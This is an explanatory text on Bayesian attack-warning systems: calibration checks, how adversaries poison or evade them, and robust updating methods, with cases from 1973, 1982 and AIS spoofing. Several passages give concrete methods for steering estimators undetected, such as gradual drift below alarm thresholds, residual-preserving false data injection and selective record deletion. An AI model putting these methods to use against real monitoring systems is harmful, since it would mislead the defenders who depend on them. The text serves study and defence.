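If a system's forecasts for a fixed date fall on average after it gives a probability of 0.2, that probability was too high. In the running example, the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 on 98.9 percent of days and jumps to 0.087 on the other 1.1 percent, so the average stays at 0.001. The staff can check this without knowing whether any attack occurred, but they have to wait for alarms, because over a few weeks without one, even a perfect Bayesian would seem to revise its forecasts downward every time.

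Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For instance, an attack within a week can't be more likely than an attack within a month, and someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against a forecaster who said it was. They asked models about events in stock-market data and calculated the largest such profit. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

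A warning staff could run both tests every day. A failure would be a good reason to distrust the system, but passing would be a much weaker reason to trust it. A system that always gives a 0.001 probability of attack the next day never revises its forecast or contradicts itself, so it would pass both tests even if the true base rate were 0.01.

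## How an adversary can steer the updates

Chance, worn sensors and poor models all cause errors in a warning system, and an adversary planning an attack has good reason to cause more. It controls much of what the system observes, including where its troops go, how much its radios transmit and what its officials say in public. It can use false data, but true observations alone can mislead a Bayesian system just as badly.

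### What an adversary can change

An adversary can add, suppress, repeat or alter observations. Each of these can affect the system's current belief (the probability it assigns to an attack) or the parameters it has learned, such as a sensor's false-alarm rate. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) uses the standard terms "poisoning" for corrupting what a model learns and "evasion" for causing a trained model to make errors.

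| What the adversary does | Effect on the current belief | Effect on the learned parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adds observations | A decoy sets off an alarm | Repeated exercises raise the learned false-alarm rate |
| Suppresses them | Radio silence hides a fleet | Preparations that stay secret make the hit rate look too high |
| Repeats them | Five articles repeat one rumor and count as five reports | Copied records count as separate cases |
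| Alters them | A false position moves a ship's track | Wrong labels teach the system the wrong error rates |

A change to the current belief takes effect immediately and can be very large. In the running example, suppressing one of two alarms lowers the probability of attack from 0.90 to 0.005. Poisoning usually takes longer, but it distorts the meaning of every later alarm until somebody corrects the parameters.

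An adversary about to attack wants the system to miss the attack. An adversary may also want a false alarm, to draw defenders to the wrong place, make them pay for a needless mobilization, or lead officials to stop trusting the system. The sensor in the running example alarms about four times a year, and about 9 percent of its alarms are real. If an adversary provoked four more false alarms a year, that share would fall to about 4 percent. If nobody updated the false-alarm rate, the system would still report a probability of 0.087 after each alarm, twice the correct figure, and officials might reasonably start to ignore it.

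An adversary's ability to steer the updates also depends on what it knows. In a white-box attack, it knows the statistical model and the data. In a gray-box attack, it knows part of this, and in a black-box attack, none of it. A foreign government's attack would usually be gray-box, since the government knows its own movements exactly but has to guess how much they count in the other side's model.

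### Wearing down an indicator

The slowest method needs no false data. Suppose that in 50 weeks without attack preparations, an adversary mobilized its reserves once. The system's learned probability of a harmless mobilization in a given week is then 1 in 50, or 0.02. If the probability that the adversary would mobilize before an attack is 0.9, a mobilization has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. It raises the probability of attack from a base rate of 0.01 a week to 0.31.

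The adversary now mobilizes in each of the next 20 weeks and sends the troops home every time. The record then contains 21 harmless mobilizations in 70 weeks, so the estimated probability of a harmless mobilization in a given week is 0.30, and the likelihood ratio has fallen to 3.

| Harmless mobilizations added | Learned probability of a harmless one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack after the next one |
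|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 23 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.03 |

The first exercise lowers the likelihood ratio the most, because the system had recorded only one harmless mobilization before it. With a longer record, each exercise would lower the ratio less. If the system had recorded 10 harmless mobilizations in 500 weeks, 20 more harmless mobilizations would still leave a ratio of about 16.

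The observations and labels here are all correct, and 0.30 is a fair estimate of how the adversary now behaves. So it doesn't help to update the false-alarm rate only with periods that someone has confirmed were quiet, because these weeks really were quiet. The adversary has made one of the best indicators nearly useless by mobilizing 20 times.

The system's one mistake is to treat the exercises as evidence only about its false-alarm rate. A government planning a surprise attack has more reason than others to hold them. If such a government is three times as likely to run the series, the series raises the weekly probability of an attack from 0.01 to about 0.03, and the next mobilization raises it to 0.08. That is still far below 0.31, and someone would have to estimate the factor of three from hardly any cases.

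Exercises also make the system discount only the indicators they reproduce. A mock mobilization includes call-ups and convoys but would rarely include, for example, an ally evacuating its citizens.

### The exercises before October 1973

Egypt's army held large maneuvers every spring and autumn from 1968. It used the autumn exercise of 1973 as cover for its October 6 attack across the Suez Canal, which it coordinated with a Syrian attack on the Golan Heights. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on September 27 and released many of them on October 4. Convoys had taken bridging equipment to the canal weeks earlier, hidden some of it there and driven back. On the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could still see Egyptian soldiers swimming and fishing.

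Israeli intelligence observed most of the build-up and attributed it to the exercise. Israel's war plans relied on 24 to 48 hours of warning, but the army got about ten hours.

American analysts reasoned in much the same way. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) says the evidence could reasonably be read to mean that the maneuvers were the same drills as in earlier years. It adds that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had "cried wolf" for two years by threatening a war that never came. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, a CIA Middle East expert also compared the maneuvers with past exercises two days before the attack.

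Historians dispute how much the exercises contributed to the surprise, though the case resembles the bottom row of the table. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, treats the surprise as a masterful success for the deception plan. Much of the Israeli literature puts more blame on what was later called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. In 1972 Sadat had given up waiting for such weapons and chosen a limited war instead, but Israeli military intelligence missed the change.

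In terms of Bayes' rule, the exercises lowered the likelihood ratio, while the Concept lowered the prior, which is the belief held before the mobilization. We can't tell from the resulting low probability which of them was at fault, because a likelihood ratio of 3 with a prior of 0.01 gives about 0.03, and so does a likelihood ratio of 45 with a prior of 0.0007.

Other evidence suggests that the exercises were not enough on their own. On the day before the war, five of the six senior Israeli military intelligence analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely, but the head of their directorate put the probability very low. A mid-September report described in the CIA collection called the Syrian movements preparations for war disguised as training. A report of September 29 described a plan for an assault by at least four Syrian divisions. On the night of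 October 4, Israel learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. An Egyptian exercise did not explain the evacuation, and the head of military intelligence later testified that the evacuation had troubled him.

The exercises may therefore have mattered most to people who already thought war unlikely and needed an innocent explanation for what they saw. A warning system with a very low prior would have the same weakness.

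Historians also disagree about how much a better warning would have helped. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) holds Israel's military commanders as responsible as its intelligence officers, because the commanders neither understood what kind of war Sadat wanted nor prepared for it. Tikvah's *No Surprise* (2023) rejects the claim that the surprise made little difference in the end.

### Poisoning a system that adapts

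If a system learns while it is in use, an adversary can keep trying to teach it something false. The faster the system adapts, the less effort this takes. In the running example, the sensor starts with a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The table shows what happens to the sensor when the adversary provokes three false alarms on three days in a row and the system learns from all of them.

| How the system learns its false-alarm rate | Estimate after three provoked alarms | Likelihood ratio of the next alarm |
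|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor of 0.9999 | 0.0103 | 92 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.98 | 0.068 | 14 |
| Changepoint detection, as in the earlier example | 0.79 | 1.2 |

The changepoint method detects a real sensor fault fastest, but that speed also makes it the easiest to fool. The adversary must attack soon after provoking the alarms, however. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, their effect halves in about 34 quiet days.

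Gradual change can be even harder to notice. Suppose a system counts vehicles at a base and alarms when the count is at least 30 above its running average, which it updates each day:

new average = 0.98 × old average + 0.02 × today's count

The average starts at 100 vehicles. If the adversary always keeps the number at the base 29 above the current average, the average rises by 0.58 a day and reaches 200 in a little under six months. The base then holds 229 vehicles, and the system has never raised an alarm. On the first day, 229 vehicles would have exceeded the threshold by 99. With a forgetting factor of 0.9999, the same rise in the average would take about 94 years, but the system would also take decades to accept an innocent expansion of the base.

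This example assumes the adversary knows the average and the threshold. An adversary that didn't know them would have to stay further below the limit and take longer.

A system that combines several forecasters can come to give too much weight to the wrong one. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.05 probability of war in a crisis, another gives 0.5, and the system starts by weighting them equally. If the crisis passes peacefully, Bayes' rule shifts the weights to 0.66 and 0.34, because the first forecaster thought peace more likely. After a second such crisis, the weights are 0.78 and 0.22. If both forecasters repeat their figures in a third crisis, the combined probability of war is 0.15, down from 0.28 in the first.

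Israel's army went on alert in April 1973 after reports that Egypt would attack in May, while the head of military intelligence insisted that war was very unlikely. No war came, and his standing rose. It is still unclear whether Egypt had intended to attack that spring, so this may not have been deliberate deception. A learning system would have given his forecasts more weight whether or not Egypt meant to deceive.

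### Steering a posterior by choosing its data

An adversary with access to the records themselves can be much more selective. Carreau and colleagues assume that the attacker can't invent data, only delete true records or copy them. They give each record a weight w, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, and 2 or more if the attacker adds copies. The result is a weighted posterior:

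P(θ | data, weights) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × P(x₂ | θ)^w₂ × … × P(xₙ | θ)^wₙ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P(θ) is the prior distribution over them, and x₁ to xₙ are the records. If every weight is 1, the formula gives ordinary Bayesian updating. Tempering uses the same formula with a single fractional weight shared by all records, but the attacker chooses each record's weight separately.

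To avoid detection, the attacker keeps the changes small. The total number of deletions and added copies can't exceed a budget B, and no record can appear more than L times:

|w₁ − 1| + |w₂ − 1| + … + |wₙ − 1| ≤ B, and every w ≤ L

An attacker may need to change only a few days in the record to steer the updates. With the full record of 300 quiet days, including three with false alarms, one alarm gave a 0.067 probability of attack. If the attacker deletes the three days with false alarms, which are 1 percent of the record, the estimated false-alarm rate falls from 0.013 to 0.0033 and the probability rises to 0.22. If the attacker copies those three days instead, the probability falls to 0.04.

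In a larger model it is much less obvious which records to change. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, derive a simple rule for the effect of each one. If h(θ) is the quantity the attacker wants to move, then

rate of change in the average of h(θ) as wᵢ increases = covariance of h(θ) and log P(xᵢ | θ)

where the average and the covariance are both taken over the current posterior. A false alarm is more probable when the false-alarm rate is high, so the covariance is positive and extra copies raise the estimated rate. The ranking of records changes as the posterior moves. In both papers, methods that kept recalculating it generally did better than one that ranked the records once.

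Carreau and colleagues had the attacker specify a complete target posterior. One test used records from 16,560 Mexican businesses in a randomized trial of small loans. The original data gave an average effect on profits of −4.71, with a 95 percent range that just included zero. After 20 deletions and copies, the average was 6.28, with a range of 0.02 to 12.43. This change would give a government a reason to expand the program that the original data did not.

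The attack can also leave other conclusions mostly intact. In a model of Boston house prices, changing about 7 percent of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimate for a house's age hardly moved. Staff who checked only a few familiar parameters could miss it.

Naveiro and colleagues studied an attacker who targets only the estimates that matter. They used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse to test whether soil that floods often contains more zinc. The estimated effect was 0.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples reduced it to 0.05, with a range from −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted samples included more than the obvious outliers. Deleting the 20 samples that individually most supported the effect was markedly less effective.

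The experiment most relevant to warning targets a decision. A regulator has to decide whether to order work on a house in Lake County, Minnesota, to reduce radon, a radioactive gas. The work costs 2,000. With data from 919 other homes, the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. The attacker then deletes the data for seven homes, none of them in Lake County. The expected health cost falls to 1,976, so the best decision is now to do nothing.

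This was possible because the model shares information between counties, so estimates for places with few measurements draw on data from the rest. A threat model that pools data from several borders would have the same weakness, and altered records from one border could change the warning for another. But the researchers chose Lake County because the decision there was already close, and the attack had to lower the expected cost by only about 9 percent. Reversing a clear decision would take a much larger change, so a warning system is most vulnerable when its probability is close to the alarm threshold.

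An adversary can also make the system less certain without changing its best estimate. In a simulation, Naveiro and colleagues increased the variance of one estimate more than tenfold while its average stayed almost the same. Officials who see a very wide range may wait for better information, and that delay might be enough to achieve the adversary's aim.

An attack aimed at one coefficient can also shift others. When the same researchers pushed one coefficient from about 2 to 0 by changing 100 of 200 records, a related coefficient moved from −0.8 to 0.7. When the attacker also tried to preserve the rest of the posterior, the related coefficient moved only to about −0.6, but the targeted one fell only to 0.5.

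These results show that Bayesian models can be fragile, but neither paper tests a real warning system, so the results don't show how easily an adversary could attack one. In both papers, the attacker knows the prior, the likelihood and the complete data set before choosing what to change. In the radon example, the attacker also knows how the regulator weighs the costs. An adversary facing a live system must act before it knows the next readings, and it would need access to the defender's records to delete any of them.

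An attacker with plenty of data may not need to know the real prior. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the house-price attack with a different prior, it picked similar records. Warning data are much scarcer than house prices, so a single record can have a large effect. If a sensor detects 19 of 20 test launches and someone deletes the one miss, the estimated hit rate rises from 0.91 to 0.95. A day of silence then divides the odds of an attack by 21 instead of 11.

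### False data that pass the checks

Systems that track objects or monitor networks usually check their readings against each other. False data injection is the attempt to change the system's estimate without failing that check. Much of the research concerns electricity grids, where a control center estimates the state of the network from many meters. In a linear model,

z = Hx + noise

where x is the true state, z is the list of readings, and the matrix H gives what each meter should read in any state. The control center finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and looks at the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings it can't explain. A large residual suggests a faulty meter.

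If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any shift c in the state, the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The residual is then

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. Two radars that both place a ship 10 kilometers too far east agree as well as they did when both were right. To do this, the attacker has to know H and control every reading that the shift would change. An attacker that controlled only one of the two radars would leave a disagreement of 10 kilometers.

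Checks over time have a similar gap. Suppose the Kalman filter from the earlier ship example, with a gain K of 0.8, predicts that the ship will stay near its last estimated position, kilometer 100. It rejects any reading more than 13 kilometers from its prediction, about two standard deviations. If an attacker replaces the radar's next reading with 150, the filter rejects it, but if the attacker sends 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 in turn, the filter accepts all five because each is within 12.5 kilometers of the updated prediction. The estimate ends at 147.5 while the ship is still at 100. Five large errors in the same direction would look suspicious together, but this filter checks them one at a time.

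False tracks also occur outside simulations. Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In June 2021, public AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams, which do not depend on AIS, showed both ships in port at Odesa. A system that combined AIS data from several websites would have found that the sites agreed, because they all carried the same false broadcasts.

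Older cases show how false signals can exploit what the other side already expects. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine commanders expected a British landing near the capital, Stanley. On May 1, British ships shelled the area to imitate the bombardment before a landing, and some Argentine soldiers believed they had repelled one. A week later, an Argentine officer reported that 16 landing craft were 15 minutes from a beach near Stanley. There were none, and a fake radio message may have caused the report.

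The British landed at San Carlos, about 50 miles from Stanley, on the night of May 20. San Carlos was on neither of two Argentine lists of possible landing sites, of fourteen and eleven entries. As with Hawaii and the US Army's list of July 1941, no amount of evidence could raise the probability of a site that was not listed. Even after the landing, Argentine commanders held troops back in case a second force came ashore near Stanley. They had already assigned a high prior probability to a landing there, so the deception needed little false evidence.

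### Reading the system's belief from its reactions

Deception is easier if the adversary can tell whether it is working. The warning system's probabilities are secret, but a government that believes an attack is coming usually does something visible, such as moving aircraft or calling up reserves. The adversary can use inverse filtering to estimate the belief behind these reactions.

Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, describe the problem for a drone flying near an enemy radar. In a warning problem, the attacker takes the place of the drone and the warning system takes the place of the radar. At each step:

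1. The attacker is in some state, such as preparing or not preparing, which it knows.
2. The warning system gets a noisy observation of that state.
3. The system updates its belief with a Bayesian filter.
4. The defender acts on the belief, and the attacker sees the action, perhaps imperfectly.

The attacker doesn't know what the system observed in step 2, so it assigns a probability to each belief the system could hold and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities after every action it sees.

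Suppose the attacker has begun preparations and faces the sensor from the running example. With the transition model used earlier, one alarm raises the system's belief to 0.091 and a second raises it to 0.90. The attacker assumes that the defender visibly reacts with a probability of 0.8 on any day when the belief is above 0.05, and with a probability of 0.05 on other days. Before looking for a reaction, the attacker puts the chance that the sensor alarmed on the first day at 0.95. If it sees no reaction, the chance is

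(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.80

After two days without a reaction, the probability that the system's belief is 0.90 is still 0.64, so silence from a slow or secretive defender should not reassure the attacker much. If the defender reacted to such beliefs 99 percent of the time, two days without a reaction would reduce that probability to 0.03.

With two possible readings a day, the list of possible beliefs has 1,024 entries after ten days and more than a billion after 30, so longer problems need approximations. *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* adds a method that uses later actions to correct estimates of earlier beliefs. In 1,000 simulated runs of six steps each, the method was more accurate on average than estimating each belief only from the actions seen up to that point. An attacker could use it after an exercise to work out when the other side had become suspicious.

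Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy also show how to estimate the accuracy of the other side's sensor from its actions, and how to choose one's own movements to learn the most about that accuracy. An exercise can thus lead the other side's warning system to give an indicator less weight, and the response to the exercise can show how accurate its sensors are.

The published evidence for these methods is theoretical or comes from simulations, and the assumptions favor the attacker. *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* assumes that the accuracy of the other side's sensor is known, which it describes as a strong assumption. Singh's (2025) dissertation, *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-Adversarial Systems*, relaxes several other assumptions by developing inverse filters for non-linear systems and for cases where neither side has a model of the system beforehand. In some numerical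 experiments, the more advanced filters did better even when they assumed the wrong kind of filter on the other side. The tests involved problems such as tracking a vehicle, where the other side reacts to every reading. A government, however, may take weeks to react to a warning and have other reasons for what it does.

Egypt did something similar in 1973 without mathematics. Sadat ordered a study of how Israel thought about its security, which drew on Israeli leaders' press interviews. Egyptian planners then fed the Israelis stories that fitted those views, such as reports of badly maintained equipment and of quarrels between Egypt and Syria. The planners could see that the deception was working because Israeli newspapers repeated the stories and Israeli officials said publicly that Egypt was not going to war.

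Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy assume that the defender doesn't know it is being probed. A defender that suspected probing could hide its reactions or stage misleading ones, and the attacker would then have to allow for deception. They leave this case to future work. Hiding reactions also has a drawback for the defender, because a visible mobilization may persuade the attacker to call off the attack.

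## Updates that resist corrupted data

In ordinary Bayesian updating, a forged reading moves the probability of attack as far as an identical real one. A robust update limits how far any single observation can move the posterior.

The simplest robust update caps the likelihood ratio. In the running example, an alarm has a ratio of 95 and raises the probability of attack from 0.001 to 0.087. With a cap of 10, one alarm raises it only to about 0.01, so an adversary who forges one gains little. But if two independent sensors detect a real attack, the probability reaches only 0.09, when it should be 0.90.

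This trade-off is unavoidable for a sensor that can only alarm or stay silent, because a forged alarm looks the same as a real one. The cap also delays warnings. In the earlier filter, where preparations begin and end with fixed probabilities, two alarms in a row from one sensor raise the probability to 0.90. With the cap, it takes four alarms to reach 0.89, and the two-day delay is a fifth of the average length of preparations.

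### Choosing the cap

In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber worked out how to derive the cap from the share of readings that might be corrupt. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, set out the method and extend it. If ε is the largest share of readings that might be corrupt, the cap is the number that satisfies

(1 − ε) × ( P(ratio below cap | no attack) + P(ratio at or above cap | attack) / cap ) = 1

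For the sensor in the running example, this becomes (1 − ε) × (0.99 + 0.95 / cap) = 1. The table gives the results for alarms from independent sensors.

| Share of readings that may be corrupt | Cap | Probability after one alarm | After two alarms | Alarms needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 (no effect) | 0.087 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 1% | 47 | 0.045 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 8% | 10 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 4 |
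| 23% | 3 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 9 |

A similar equation sets a minimum ratio for evidence against an attack, which limits the effect of suppressed alarms. If 8 percent of readings may be corrupt, a silent day has a ratio of 0.14 instead of 0.05. Above about 47 percent, corruption could make quiet days and attack days indistinguishable by any test.

Huber proved that these limits give the best possible protection against the most damaging corruption of the assumed size. A test by Saha and Ramdas multiplies the limited ratios, slightly rescaled, and gives a warning when the product reaches a threshold such as 100. With that threshold, the chance that the test ever gives a false warning is at most 1 in 100, however long it runs, even if an adversary sees all past readings before choosing the next corruption.

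However, the guarantee assumes a limit on what the adversary can do each day. With ε at 8 percent, the adversary can raise the chance of an alarm on a quiet day from 0.01 to about 0.09, but can't force one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an adversary who does nothing for 300 days and then forges three alarms in a row, even though only 1 percent of the readings are corrupted.

A cap designed for the worst case also delays detection when the real signal is clearer than in that case. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, therefore estimate the distribution of readings from past data and set the cap and floor to suit it. As the tolerated chance of a false warning shrinks, their test's average wait for a true warning approaches the shortest possible.

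This would hardly help the sensor in the running example. Even if the test used the sensor's exact alarm rate during preparations, the cap would rise only from 10 to about 11, because any alarm could still be one of the corrupt 8 percent. The proof also assumes that all the readings come from one fixed distribution. After a long quiet spell, the test's estimate would describe quiet days and would take time to adjust to readings from an attack.

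### Discounting readings that are far off

Sensors with graded readings allow a better compromise, since a reading far from anything expected is more likely to be wrong. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, give each reading a weight w that depends on how surprising it is:

new belief ∝ old belief × P(reading | state)^w

w = 1 / (1 + d² / c²)

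Here d is the distance between the reading and the prediction, in standard deviations of the sensor's noise, and c sets how quickly the weight falls. The update resembles Murphy's tempering but gives each reading its own power. It is one of the generalised Bayesian methods mentioned earlier. Implementing it in a Kalman filter only requires dividing the measurement variance by w.

The earlier ship example shows the effect. The filter expects the ship at kilometer 100, give or take 6, and the radar is accurate to within 3. With c set to 3, the new estimates are:

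| Radar reading | Ordinary Kalman filter | Weighted filter |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 108 | 106.4 |
| 120 | 116 | 108.1 |
| 150 | 140 | 105.6 |
| 200 | 180 | 103.1 |

A reading about 20 kilometers off moves the weighted filter's estimate the most, by about 8 kilometers, and more extreme readings move it less. Duran-Martin and Altamirano's team proved more generally that one corrupted reading can change the posterior by an arbitrarily large amount in an ordinary Kalman filter, but only up to a fixed limit in a filter with suitable weights.

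They also simulated an object moving in two dimensions, in 500 runs of 1,000 steps. About 5 percent of the readings were centered on twice the object's true coordinates. In the sample run they show, the weighted filter tracked the object correctly and the ordinary one did not. The weighted filter was as fast as the ordinary one, while two older robust filters took 3.7 and 5.3 times as long. A variant that discarded every reading beyond a threshold occasionally made large errors.

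The weights slow the filter's response when a surprising reading is true. If the ship really has moved to kilometer 150, the ordinary filter is within 3 kilometers of it after two readings, but the weighted filter takes seven (assuming the same uncertainty before each reading). Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not robust to sudden jumps in the state itself.

### Outliers that look like changepoints

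In a system that also looks for changepoints, an outlier can do more damage, because the system may take it for the start of a new run and discard what it has learned. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, address this with a different update:

new belief ∝ old belief × exp( P(reading | θ)^β / β − S / (1 + β) )

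where θ stands for the model's parameters and S is the sum of P(z | θ)^(1 + β) over every possible reading z. As β approaches zero, the formula turns into Bayes' rule. Larger values give less influence to readings that the model considers improbable.

With β at 0.35, the ratio in the running example is 9.6 for an alarm and 0.16 for a silent day, almost the same as Huber's limits for 8 percent corruption. When a sensor has only two possible readings, a robust rule can do little except shrink both ratios toward 1.

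Knoblauch and colleagues apply the update to both the parameters and the run-length probabilities. For linear regression models, they prove that, with suitable settings, a single outlier of any size can't make a changepoint more probable than the continuation of the current run. They tested the method on the well-drilling measurements that Adams and MacKay had used, but kept the outliers, which earlier studies had usually removed. The standard method's most probable run length dropped to zero 145 times, and more than 90 percent of the changepoints declared on that basis were false. A more careful reading of its output still resulted in eight outliers being labeled as changepoints. The robust version produced no such errors and had a 10 percent lower squared prediction error.

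Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, deal with the same problem in a model that keeps a library of regimes and adds new ones as needed. They update each regime's parameters with the weights described above, but prove that this is not enough. If a reading is extreme enough, the model will explain it by inventing a new regime. They therefore let the regime change only between batches of B readings, and score each possible regime on the whole batch:

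score of regime s = log P(s | previous regime) + sum over the batch of w × log P(reading | s)

With both protections, the effect of an outlier on the regimes and on their parameters has an upper limit.

In a simulation with three regimes and 2,500 readings, 1 percent of them extreme outliers, the batched method had an average forecast error of 46.1, compared with 101.7 for the ordinary model. Weighting without batching did not reduce the error (103.8). Both models without batching detected more than 30 false regimes. The batched method detected nearly all of the true regime changes, compared with 36 percent for the ordinary model.

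With batching, detection was delayed by 3.4 readings on average, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary model. At one reading a day, the delay with batching is about a third of the ten days that preparations last in the running example. The gain was smaller on real data. On hourly electricity readings from 2017 to 2020, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.47. In a test on stock-market orders, where regimes change quickly, the tuning procedure selected batches of a single reading, which removes the protection.

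### Why a planner can get around these limits

All three methods limit the effect of a single strange reading or a short burst of them. This is usually enough for random errors, which point in different directions and tend to cancel out. But an attacker can make every error point the same way and keep each one small enough for the system to accept.

For example, an attacker who controls the radar can place each false reading 20 kilometers ahead of the weighted filter's current prediction. Each reading moves the track by about 8 kilometers, so seven are enough to move it by 50 kilometers. In the earlier attack, the filter rejected anything more than 13 kilometers from its prediction, and the attacker could move its track by about 10 kilometers per reading. The weights therefore give almost no extra protection against this attacker, although they work well against a faulty radar.

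A check on the accumulated errors would catch this, but the attacker can delay detection by making smaller shifts. In the same example, readings normally differ from the prediction by about 6.7 kilometers in either direction. If the check reacts when the sum of the errors exceeds three standard deviations, an attacker who shifts the readings by an average of 5 kilometers from the prediction can expect to reach the limit after about 16 readings, when the track has moved about 65 kilometers. With an average shift of 1 kilometer, this takes about 400 readings, and the track moves more than 300 kilometers. Smaller shifts therefore let the attacker move the track farther, and the attacker has to stop only when another source shows where the ship is.

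A cap on likelihood ratios has the same weakness. The 200 unconfirmed reports of missiles in Cuba, at a ratio of 1.1 each, would all have passed under a cap of 10. A cap also doesn't protect an indicator that an adversary has weakened with repeated exercises. After 20 harmless mobilizations, the next one has a ratio of only 3, so the cap doesn't affect it.

### Inferring which sources to trust

The system can treat the reliability of each source as another unknown instead of limiting each reading. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the adversary has just taken over a sensor and will make it alarm every day. One alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 48 and raises the probability of attack to 0.046. A second alarm from the same sensor raises it only to 0.08, because the probability that the adversary controls the sensor is now 0.91. Further alarms from that sensor don't raise the probability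 of attack.

If the second alarm comes from another sensor, which has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the probability of attack is 0.70. This is a much better trade-off than a cap of 10, under which three forged alarms from one sensor produce even odds of an attack and alarms from two separate sensors give a probability of only 0.09.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, apply the idea to vehicles and roadside sensors that share what they detect. Their system keeps a probability distribution over how trustworthy each participant is and updates it with a hidden Markov model. It uses laser scans to determine which objects each participant should be able to detect, so that a car doesn't lose trust for missing a pedestrian behind a truck. It then compares each participant's reports with the combined picture and gives less weight to participants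 with low estimated trust. In simulated city traffic, this removed 94 percent of the extra error that attacks caused, and the system identified compromised participants with nearly 90 percent accuracy.

Trust here depends partly on agreement with other trusted participants, so an adversary who controls most participants could make the honest ones look unreliable. For example, a system that counted every website carrying the false ship tracks near Sevastopol as a separate source might have distrusted the webcams that contradicted them. An adversary can also build trust by sending accurate reports for years before sending a false one.

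In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) go further by switching off suspect sensors. Their system records which sensors contribute to each part of the overall estimate. When an anomaly detector flags one part, the system uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each contributing sensor is under attack. If the probability for a sensor is neither high nor low, the system moves in a way that should make the estimates with and without that sensor differ as much as possible. In experiments on balancing a pendulum, this clearly outperformed methods that discount outliers, especially during long attacks.

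A warning staff can't provoke an adversary's army to see how it responds, but it can point a satellite at a base when it doubts a report from there. However, the passive part of the method relies on the anomaly detector, which raises no alert if an attacker keeps the false data consistent with the model, as in the electricity-grid example. Andersson and Dán also assume that attacks on different sensors are independent, which is unlikely if one government plans them all.

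### Modelling the attacker

A cap treats all corruption alike, but an adversary preparing an attack has more reason to suppress alarms than to forge them. An explicit attacker model can account for this. Earlier work mostly relied on game theory and assumed that each side knows the other's aims. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption and simulate the attacker's choices while treating the attacker's aims as uncertain.

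Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker as a probability distribution over what the defender sees, given the true reading. The defender then works backwards:

P(true reading | reading seen) ∝ P(reading seen | true reading) × P(true reading)

and averages the forecast over all the possible true readings.

In the running example, suppose the adversary suppresses half of the alarms during preparations. A silent day then has a likelihood ratio of 0.53 instead of 0.05. If the adversary's method either works every day or never works, ten silent days have a combined ratio of about 0.55, so they hardly count against an attack. Without an attacker model, the same ten days would divide the odds of an attack by about ten trillion. With the model, however, the system can no longer provide near certainty that all is quiet,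 and somebody has to choose the figure of one half.

Arce and colleagues tested several defences on images of handwritten digits that an attacker had slightly altered. The table shows the results under a strong attack, with the average logarithmic loss in the last column. A lower loss means better probabilities, and giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would result in a loss of 2.3.

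| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 | 16.3 |
| Standard training on attacked images | 0.87 | 0.14 | 14.9 |
| Training on a mixture of simulated attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Working backwards from the image seen | 0.89 | 0.81 | 4.1 |

The last two defences usually chose the right digit even under attack, but their probabilities were worse than an uninformed forecaster's because they were far too confident when wrong. A warning system with this fault could badly mislead officials, who act on the probability and rarely see a clear right answer.

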